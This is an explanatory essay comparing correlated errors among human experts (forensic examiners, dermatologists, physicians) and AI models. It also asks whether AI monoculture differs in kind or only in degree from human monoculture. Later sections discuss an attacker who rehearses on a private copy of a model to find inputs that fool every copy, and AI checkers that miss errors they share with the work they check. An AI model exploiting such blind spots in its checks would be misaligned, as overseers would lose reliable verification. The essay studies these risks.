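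When experts share a belief about what helps patients, a more precise instrument may not show whether they are right. The LEAP trial exposed the mistake about peanuts by having some families do the opposite of what doctors had advised, but it lasted years and needed hundreds of children. Researchers can't run such a trial for every accepted practice, and they are least likely to try when nobody doubts the advice.

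### Blind tests with known answers

A laboratory can test whether its examiners are accurate, and not only consistent, by giving them samples whose origin it already knows, disguised as ordinary cases. There is good evidence that the disguise matters. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020), in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, describe two studies from the 1970s in which drug-testing laboratories (24 in one study, 10 in the other) missed more drugs when they didn't know they were being tested. A 2001 study of blood-lead tests at two large state laboratories also found more errors in blind tests. Yet only 10% of American forensic laboratories ran blind tests in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002.

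Houston's programme shows that a local laboratory can run blind tests. Between 2015 and 2018, staff completed 901 blind cases, all satisfactorily, and recognised only 51 as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat. According to Hundl and colleagues' figures, supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, compared with $28,000 for the ordinary tests that the laboratory also bought. They estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time employees, and it also depends on the police to help disguise the cases.

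The perfect score is weaker evidence that the methods are sound. About three-quarters of the cases were tests for alcohol or drugs, which rely on chemical analysis. Only 25 were firearms cases with planted evidence, so even if they were typical, the true rate of unsatisfactory results could be as high as 11%.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported on 51 test cases. Examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns, and never ruled out a true match. But when two items came from different guns, they called 106 of 143 comparisons (74%) inconclusive. The laboratory counted these answers as satisfactory because the profession's standards allow them. Some may have been right, since the organisers deliberately included difficult items. But a test that applies the profession's own standard can't show whether that standard makes examiners too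 reluctant to rule out a gun.

Test cases with known answers can reveal a shared error even when they aren't disguised as real work. The fire investigators in Las Vegas knew they were taking part in an exercise, and nearly all of them still misjudged where the fires had started.

### Reviewers who work differently

The forensic examiners might have a second method that is just as accurate, is also 90% likely to be sound, and has flaws unrelated to those of the first. If one examiner from each method reported a match, together they would multiply the odds by about 43 (6.6 × 6.6), compared with at most 8.9 for any number of examiners using one method. Even agreement from a reviewer who is right only 60% of the time can add slightly more than agreement from a second conventional examiner, provided that nothing misleads both that reviewer and the first examiner.

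The evidence that dissimilar reviewers catch shared mistakes in practice is mostly indirect. Trainee cardiologists all correctly read an ECG that most other participants got wrong, and laboratories using other gentamicin tests had results that could have exposed Roche's error. Neither was an experiment that assigned dissimilar reviewers to the same cases, so they don't show how many shared mistakes such reviewers would catch in routine work.

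Dissimilar reviewers also raise more false alarms if they are less accurate. The one who is right 60% of the time would dispute 40% of true matches, and someone would have to resolve each dispute. Koerbin and colleagues recommend investigating any change in the gap between two laboratory methods, particularly for tests that have long been in use.

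## AI models' errors compared with human experts' errors

An AI model's value as a second opinion depends on how closely its errors match those of people and of other models. A model hasn't been through medical school and isn't under social pressure to agree with senior colleagues, so it might catch mistakes that doctors share. But it was trained on what people have written, including their mistakes, and other models were trained on much of the same text.

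### Copies of one model and different models

Two runs of the same model can give different answers because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked small models to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about common misconceptions. The errors of two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for runs of different models.

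The correlation between runs of one model depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely affected accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation was only 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. The runs became more independent because they made more random mistakes, not because they had learned anything different.

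Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen models each answered 529 questions hundreds of times. About 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors came from its average error on each question, which every run shared. The rest varied independently from run to run. Averaging thirty runs therefore reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced the error by at least 74% if the runs had been right on average about each question.

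When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the shared error stayed the same.

Different models also shared errors on these questions. All fifteen overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching at around two million. But this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error shared across a typical model's runs. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the error that the models shared.

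*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found a smaller gap. Each of its 21 judges was a model paired with a prompt, so its figure for similar judges covers models from one family rather than copies of one model.

| Task | Error correlation, same model or family | Error correlation, different models or families |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
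| Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Under the 1/ρ rule, any number of copies or close relatives of a model would be worth at most 1.1 to 1.9 independent models in these studies, and any number of different models would be worth at most 1.7 to 2.9. Buying from several companies helps, but not nearly in proportion to the number of companies.

Begin and colleagues compared models before and after a common late stage of training that steers them towards the kinds of answers raters prefer. The correlation between runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. This is good evidence that the training makes each model more consistent with itself, but it doesn't show that different companies' models become more alike.

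*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the broadest evidence on errors shared by different models, covering 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

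Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Most of the excess correlation in Jo and colleagues' leaderboard data disappeared once they allowed for question difficulty. The 60% figure therefore doesn't establish that shared training is why models often give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also didn't give the leaderboard questions to people, so there is no human figure to compare it with.

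### Panels of AI judges

Companies often use AI models to grade other models' answers, and some use panels in the hope that one model will catch another's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The three most similar pairs were all models from different companies.

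Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are among the newest models with published error correlations. Each model had to pick the better of two responses, and they matched the benchmark's labels 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight models were right only 66% of the time on the same pairs, but their error correlation was 0.20.

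Mistakes in the labels could explain part of this difference. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each strong judge independently makes a real mistake on 4% of pairs. Each judge then disagrees with the labels 7.7% of the time, which is close to the rate for the three real judges. Their apparent error correlation is 0.46, even though their real mistakes are independent. Two weak judges who each make independent mistakes on a third of pairs would have an apparent correlation of only 0.02. Wrong labels can therefore make models' errors look more correlated as the models improve.

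Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between leading models barely changed after they controlled for how hard each pair was for the smaller models. But this control may not account for mislabelled pairs, because weak judges are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Mislabelling is a less convincing explanation for their second dataset, where the three models matched the labels only 71% of the time and had a correlation of 0.60, because a very large share of those labels would have to be wrong.

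A panel of six leading models was worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding the five small models raised this to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote also rose, from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated 96% of the mistakes that a cheaper kind of grading model had made most confidently, when about 50% was expected. The overlap across all mistakes was smaller, but still higher than expected on every set of graded answers.

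Some pairs of models are less similar. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from the intended result on 62 tasks. Most of the models had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with one another, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, however, a Claude and a Gemini model were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60. So a low correlation on one task doesn't guarantee independence on another.

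### People and models on the same cases

None of these figures shows that models are more alike than people. To test that, researchers must have people and models judge the same cases, then compare pairs of people with pairs of models.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared the mistakes of image-recognition programs and people. The programs made very similar mistakes to one another, even when their designs differed. People also made similar mistakes to one another, but the overlap between their mistakes and the programs' was only slightly above chance. Recognising everyday objects takes no professional training, so the study can't show how much a shared profession adds to the similarity of people's mistakes.

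*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two certified dermatologists with two image-recognition models on 656 photographs of skin lesions. Biopsies, rather than anyone's reading of the photographs, had established which lesions were malignant. Both dermatologists were right about 356 lesions, both were wrong about 155, and only one was right about the other 145.

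These counts imply a correlation of between 0.51 and 0.61 between the two dermatologists' errors, depending on how much they differed in accuracy. On average, each was wrong on about 35% of the lesions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most about 12%, but both were wrong on about 24%. When one was wrong, the other was also wrong about two-thirds of the time.

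The two models also tended to be right or wrong together, but less so than the dermatologists. This is the clearest case in which human experts' errors were more alike than AI models' errors, though it compares only one pair of each. The models date from 2017 and 2020. Dermatologists who can examine a patient may also make different mistakes from those who see only a photograph.

The models' joint failures also varied by skin tone, which a single correlation for all patients would not have shown. On the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind.

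Toups and colleagues also examined commercial systems that recognise facial expressions, speech or the sentiment of a text. On one set of faces, the best of three systems misclassified 28% of the pictures. All three misclassified the same 15%, compared with the 4% expected if their errors had been independent. The researchers easily labelled a sample of faces from another set that all three systems had misclassified.

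*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* seems to find the opposite of the skin study. It estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on its three sets of questions, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. These figures imply error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models.

But the correct answer to each question was defined as the one most of 100 people chose. If 80 of them misread a sentence in the same way, their answer counted as correct, and a model that read the sentence correctly was marked wrong. The method therefore excludes errors that most people share but counts errors that the models share. The human figure also comes from answers drawn at random from the 100 people, rather than from tracking the same individuals across questions. These people were not experts in a relevant field.

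Knight and Leveson's missile-defence problem allows a fairer comparison of students with AI agents, because a reference program determines the right output. Which group's programs were more independent depends on the measure. Joint failures exceeded the number expected under independence by a larger factor among the students' programs than among the agents', but majority voting helped the students' programs far more. For an engineer who plans to use voting, the students' programs were therefore more independent.

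### The forecasting comparison

Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* makes the most explicit claim that models are more alike than people. It compares a correlation of 0.77 among three models with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. For the questions the models answered, Spiro had only the combined forecast of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, which can't be used to calculate the correlation between individual forecasters.

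The crowd's accuracy nevertheless suggests that individual forecasters' errors were correlated at well above 0.3. A crowd's squared error should be roughly a typical member's squared error multiplied by the correlation between members' errors. This crowd's squared error was 0.084, so a correlation of 0.3 would put a typical member's at about 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

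If a typical member was as accurate as the best of the three models, which had a squared error of 0.161, the correlation between members' errors was about 0.5. If members were more accurate than that, the correlation was higher. This estimate is rough because Metaculus combines forecasts with a weighted median instead of a simple average, but it removes much of the supposed gap between people and models.

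Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in information rather than reasoning. The models saw only the question and some background, while people on Metaculus could follow the news and update their forecasts. But the models made their forecasts in 2025 about questions that had closed as early as 2019, so their training data may have included some of the answers. Leaving out the questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the correlation.

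Spiro also found that the models' biases resembled those of people who could not yet have consulted ChatGPT. On questions that closed before November 2022, the models' average errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's. The models and the crowd both overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

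That is plausible, but the result rests on only five subject areas and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). It also has the same weakness as the 0.77. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions, and if unusually few of those events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic. For questions that closed later, the correlation was −0.28, although the change could easily be due to chance.

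### Mixed groups of people and models

A doctor who wants a second opinion from an AI model needs to know whether it tends to miss the same diagnoses as the doctor. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the platform Barnett and colleagues had used. Physicians had already submitted more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases.

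The average physician's list left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, compared with 34% for the best model's list. When the best model missed the diagnosis, a physician still listed it 30% of the time, compared with the 51% expected if their errors were independent. The published percentages imply an error correlation of about 0.3 between a physician and either the best or the worst of the five models, so a model provides a useful but far from independent second opinion.

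Zöller and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, especially when both were wrong. They conclude that mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models because physicians and models make different kinds of errors. But their main results don't include how often two physicians agreed on a wrong diagnosis, so these results don't show whether two models' errors are more alike than two physicians' errors.

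Barnett and colleagues' results don't settle this either, because they give only an upper limit for the correlation between two users, and most of the users were students or trainees.

Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models made the group more accurate. Both models were also more accurate than the average physician, so this doesn't prove that their errors were more independent than another physician's would have been. Adding one physician to any of the models also improved the results, even though most of the models were better than the average physician, which shows the benefit of independence more clearly. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and adding a physician may help a more accurate model less.

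Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether people and models make similar errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems, such as whether a bowl of soup gets warmer or colder, and the same changes misled both people and models. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people and models made similar types of errors on 56 reasoning tasks.

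In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models and people who failed the same memory test often got different parts of it wrong. In *Edustories* (2026), education experts and models predicted how teachers' responses to classroom problems had turned out. The experts tended to mistake failures for short-term successes, while the models mostly confused short-term success with long-term success. These differences can help protect people from errors, because a disagreement between an expert and a model gives someone a reason to check the answer.

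### The comparison that is missing

The fairest comparisons don't show that models' errors are generally more alike than experts' errors. Two dermatologists' errors were more alike than those of two older models, and the programming experiments had mixed results. The dermatologists' error correlation in the skin study was at least 0.51, close to the 0.56 among three leading models in 2026, though the tasks have little in common. There is much stronger evidence that copies of one model make more similar errors than different models do.

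No study described here compares pairs of human experts with pairs of leading 2026 models on the same cases. Such a study would need several experts who each judge every case without conferring, and models from several companies, each run several times. It would also need a ground truth from a source other than the experts and models, such as a biopsy. According to simulations by Klein and colleagues, even 400 cases would barely be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.5.

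Breast screening in England already provides the human half of this comparison, since two people separately read each of hundreds of thousands of mammograms. Researchers could run several AI models on the same images and count the cancers that both models in each pair missed. Reviewers would then have to judge which of the cancers found later had been visible at the time, without knowing whether people or models had missed them, to avoid bias.

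## Whether AI monoculture differs from human monoculture in degree or in kind

In one recent test, the errors of three leading AI models were about as correlated as those of two dermatologists in a separate test. Any argument that AI monoculture is a new kind of problem must therefore rest on something other than the correlation between different models' errors.

A difference in kind would be a property that human decisions could never have, however closely people's errors were correlated. If a profession could reach the same state by sharing more of its training, rules and formulas, AI would only be further along a familiar scale. The argument for a difference in kind has four premises:

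- Copies of a model are exact, so none of them dissents when the others are wrong.
- One fault takes effect at once across many professions and countries.
- An attacker who finds an input that fools one copy can use it against all of them.
- The same model may both do a piece of work and check it.

### A thousand deciders

Imagine 1,000 doctors, or 1,000 copies of a model, who all judge the same cases and are each wrong on 1% of them. On average, ten are wrong about any given case, whatever the correlation between their errors. The correlation affects how far the number strays from ten. Its standard deviation is:

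√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ))

This gives about 3 if the errors are independent, 45 if ρ is 0.2, and 99 if all 1,000 are identical.

A correlation of 0.2 between doctors' errors can arise in very different ways. It can arise when about 5% of cases are hard, each doctor independently gets 21% of those wrong, and nobody gets the others wrong. On a hard case, about 208 of 1,000 doctors are then wrong. It can also arise when all the doctors follow one shared rule on a random fifth of cases and judge independently on the rest, with a 1% error rate in both groups. All 1,000 doctors are then wrong on one case in 500.

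| Deciders | Standard deviation | Cases in 10,000 on which all are wrong | Average number wrong on the worst kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| ρ = 0.2 because of hard cases | 45 | 0 | 208 |
| ρ = 0.2 because of a shared rule | 45 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Identical | 99 | 100 | 1,000 |

Experts whose errors are modestly correlated can therefore all be wrong at once, just as identical copies can, though in this example it happens a fifth as often.

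If each wrong decision harms one person, and the harms add up, all four groups do the same harm in the long run. Concentration matters when 1,000 mistakes at once do more than 100 times the harm of ten. For example, a health service might be able to correct up to 50 mistakes about any one case before they hurt anyone. Independent deciders would almost never exceed that limit. Identical ones would leave an average of 9.5 mistakes per case uncorrected (950 on 1% of cases). The doctors with hard cases would leave 7.6, and those with a shared rule 1.9, although both groups have the same error correlation.

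Financial markets have a similar limit, because they can absorb one trader's sale more easily than thousands of sales at once. The blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* (elmerdata, 2026) quotes a 2025 Bank of England warning that traders who rely on a few AI models may take increasingly correlated positions.

### Copies that cannot disagree

Exact copying rules out dissent under some conditions. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that two users who send the same message to the same deterministic algorithm must get the same answer. To test how well people and language models can avoid giving matching answers, they also asked 301 Americans and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet.

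| Instruction | Two people match | Two copies of a model match | Two different models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Try to match a partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Try to differ from a partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model were much worse than people at giving different answers, though their answers usually did differ. The rate of unwanted matches ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma3-27B. Any real city counted as a valid answer, so the experiment measured how similar the answers were, not how often the copies were wrong together.

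There is also a simple remedy, which is to choose at random. Someone who picks at random from *n* options will match a partner one time in *n*, whatever the partner does, so two copies of a model that chose letters of the alphabet at random would match about 4% of the time. Models matched less often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many valid answers and then pick one at random.

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap*, make a stronger claim about agents that learn. When several agents share the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a standard training method keeps them symmetrical and pushes them towards one particular outcome, often a worse one than they could have reached. The danger is easiest to see when agents need to act differently, as when two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge. Two people who follow the same highway code can still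 agree that one of them will wait. Ballestero and colleagues' analysis suggests that this apparent difference in kind disappears once the agents can choose at random or differ in some relevant way.

Random variation is less useful when the purpose of dissent is to find the right answer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* distinguishes errors caused by chance in the training process from errors caused by gaps in the data. Rerunning the training can correct only the first kind. If one qualified loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from it. Ten models trained on that sample may then all reject the group's members. With 5,000 cases, the chance of such a gap falls below 1%. Doctors whose textbooks all leave out a rare disease have the same problem, and consulting more of these doctors doesn't solve it.

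Using a variety of good models may not protect everyone. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Allocation Multiplicity* that structural biases can lead all equally good models to treat some qualified people as risky.

### One fault in many places

Some human errors cross professions and borders. Irrelevant numbers influenced judges in four countries, and radiologists and police officers both overlooked things in plain view. A fault in a model may affect fewer professions than these errors do, since false information about a drug will mislead doctors but not judges.

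Speed is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because a company can change a model for all its users overnight, while people take years to retrain. But organisations that share a formula can also change quickly, as American transplant hospitals did.

How similar users of a shared model become depends on which choices they delegate to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined Kaggle contests, in which developers compete to solve the same data problem. The choices developers made themselves remained diverse, while those they delegated to AI converged on common defaults. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models and found similarities between them, but also some diversity when users worded their prompts differently.

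*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined which shared components make AI systems fail the same people. Sharing training data had this effect, but the results were more complicated for sharing a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt to their own purposes. Two hospitals that build on the same foundation model therefore don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

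A shared error may also fade if the environment responds to it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents reached an extreme consensus on the first day. In the simulation, prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices, and the market's institutions determined whether the consensus lasted. Medicine has weaker corrections of this kind, because no price rises to discourage a wrong diagnosis when more doctors make it.

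### Attackers who can rehearse

The average of ten wrong deciders per case holds only if nobody chooses the cases, and an attacker will look for the worst ones. If the 1,000 deciders err independently, no input can be expected to fool more than about ten of them. If they are identical copies, an attacker who can run one copy in private needs about 100 random attempts, on average, to find an input that fools it, and the same input will fool all 1,000.

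The doctors who share a rule on a fifth of cases have the same weakness, but it is harder to exploit. Only one case in 500 fools them all, and an attacker would have to test each candidate case on a real doctor, who might remember earlier attempts and become suspicious. A model can be restarted with no memory of those attempts. Greater correlation between people's errors would not make this possible with a person, so it is a difference in kind.

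Some tools that professions used before AI also let people work out in private which inputs would change a result, as anyone who knows a printed formula can. A company that runs a model can watch for repeated probing or change the model, so real attacks may be harder than calculations suggest.

Job applicants can exploit a shared method in a milder way, by learning what it rewards. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single simple algorithm may encourage this, but argue that a combined score could discourage it. If employers average the scores of ten algorithms, a trick that adds ten points on just one algorithm raises an applicant's average by one point, while a real improvement that adds three points on every algorithm raises it by three.

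### A model that checks its own work

The Gradient Institute (2026) warns that when AI agents check one another and all agree, the agreement may come from a weakness they share. A supervisor may take this agreement as a sign that the work is sound.

The size of the problem depends on how correlated the errors are. If each decider is wrong on 1% of cases and their errors have correlation ρ, a checker who judges the case afresh repeats a given mistake with probability 0.01 + 0.99ρ. That is 1% if the checker is independent, 21% if ρ is 0.2, and 68% if ρ is 0.68, the correlation that Begin and colleagues found between runs of the same small model. Checking may be easier than doing the work, in which case a copy of the model would catch more mistakes than this.

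Using a copy of a model to check the original's work is closer to having someone reread their own work, which can still catch slips. The copies' errors are therefore highly correlated but not identical, and an organisation can overlook that correlation. It can also overlook correlated errors between people, as crime laboratories did when they relied on second examiners.

### When a better shared method gives worse results

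A small hiring example shows how a shared algorithm can be more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, as Kleinberg and Raghavan proved.

Three applicants are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer, and two firms each hire one of them, in random order. Recruiters rank the applicants imperfectly and independently. Each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, so a recruiter ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time. Instead of using recruiters, both firms can buy the same algorithmic ranking, in which each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.46 times as likely, so the best applicant comes first 60% of the time.

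| A firm uses | Its rival uses | Average value of the firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 2.241 |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 2.277 |
| Recruiter | Algorithm | 2.229 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they do worse than if both had kept their recruiters. The algorithm ranks the best applicant last 12.7% of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. Separate recruiters both pass over the best applicant less often, 11.6% of the time, because the recruiter at the firm that hires later evaluates the remaining applicants independently.

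The loss in this example is about a quarter of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this type. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself, and the gap is usually much smaller. Because that limit still allows half the possible value to be lost, the reassurance depends on the smaller gap in typical cases.

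The proof does not require the shared ranking to come from a computer. Two firms that bought the same ranking from a human recruitment agency would face the same problem.

### People whom every system rejects

Other critics care less about the average quality of decisions than about who bears the mistakes. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong the person it misjudges. They are concerned about one system replacing thousands of human deciders, each with their own criteria, because it then shuts the same person out everywhere.

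*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this concern. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. Applicants who weren't recommended were unlikely to get any further.

Of those who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have got none. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

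Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani's team concluded that algorithmic monoculture produces "qualitatively different" dynamics in the labour market.

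The comparison doesn't establish that AI monoculture differs in kind from human monoculture. Researchers made the invented applications equally appealing apart from the traits under study, such as race and age, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ in many more ways, and even independent recruiters would often reject the same ones. The pymetrics models also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so much of the correlation may come from a shared test, as when a student sends one exam result to several universities. It is also not known which of the rejections were mistakes.

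Hedden and Raghavan respond to the worry about exclusion by arguing that the number of jobs determines how many applicants are left out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm can be the top remaining choice at the next. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work.

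This reply is strong for jobs, but correct diagnoses aren't scarce the way jobs are. If every doctor misses a patient's illness, no other patient gets a better diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their point also applies to donated kidneys, where a shared error mainly changes who gets one.

### Combining models

Hedden and Raghavan mainly propose combining many systems into one. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 applicants whose true abilities had a standard deviation of 1. Each assessment had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms that shared the average of all the assessments made the best hires. Firms that each used their own assessment did almost as well, and firms that all relied on a single assessment did worst.

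A combined system is still a monoculture, because all its users make the same errors, but it may make fewer errors than a single model. If combining models reduced the error rate in the 1,000-decider example from 1% to 0.1%, everyone would be wrong together on ten cases in 10,000, half as many as the doctors who share a rule on a fifth of cases.

The benefit of averaging several models' assessments depends on the models making different errors. Averaging ten independent assessments reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.16, but only to 0.37 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that both people and algorithms make correlated errors, noting that hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. They also concede that collecting every manager's opinion might defeat the purpose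 of using an algorithm.

They are more persuaded by another objection, that a monoculture may stop learning. If a good treatment happens not to help its first few patients, and all doctors consult the same records and choose whatever looks best, they may never try it again. Separate groups with their own records are less likely to all give up on it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely to misidentify the better of two options.

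Universal guidelines carry the same risk. Companies can reduce it by having a model experiment on purpose, much as doctors run trials.

### Testing a model and correcting it

An exact copy of a model is useful to investigators as well as attackers. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a sample of past applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with results. Human recruiters would have needed to make about 465,000 judgments to do the same, and they would have grown tired and remembered earlier candidates.

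Such tests reveal only what investigators look for. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers combined all positions and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment rules. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that in about 11% of them, Black applicants were recommended at a significantly lower rate than the most successful group, less than four-fifths of that group's rate. They could do this only because the company gave them the data.

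A company can also correct a model for everyone at once, but the correction may not help the people whom every system fails. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that when one commercial system became more accurate, the benefits went to people whom competing systems already classified correctly. A correction can introduce a new shared error too, as Roche's revised gentamicin test did.

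### From a printed formula to a model

All four premises of the argument for a difference in kind can be true, or nearly true, without any AI. Suppose every doctor in a country decided whom to refer to a specialist by applying one printed formula to a patient's test results. Apart from slips in arithmetic, the doctors' errors would have a correlation of 1. No doctor would dissent, and a misprint would affect every clinic that received the new edition. A patient who wanted a referral could work out which results to fake, and a doctor who checked a colleague's decision would apply the same formula.

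Replacing the formula with a model that reads the same results and always gives the same answers would not change any patient's treatment. People achieve exact copying whenever they follow a rule exactly, so it can't be what separates AI monoculture from human monoculture.

A formula usually covers one part of a decision. A doctor who uses the kidney equation still has to take a history, consider other illnesses and choose a treatment. A general model could do all of this. Suppose a decision has five steps, each step independently goes wrong for 1% of patients, and any wrong step makes the decision wrong. Each doctor then makes the wrong decision for 4.9% of patients. The correlation between two doctors' errors depends on how many steps they leave to the same model.

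| Steps that every doctor leaves to the model | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.59 |
| All five | 1 |

The correlation rises gradually, and no new kind of error appears at any point. By this test, AI monoculture differs from human monoculture in degree, though the degree could be large. Before AI, a profession could remove all dissent only from the steps it could reduce to a rule. AI can also remove it from work that used to require judgment.

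The formula is also easier for an outsider to criticise than the model. Anyone who read the old kidney equation could see the race factor and ask why it was there. A language model's faults aren't written out, so its critics have to find a shared error by testing the model on patients whose correct diagnosis they already know.
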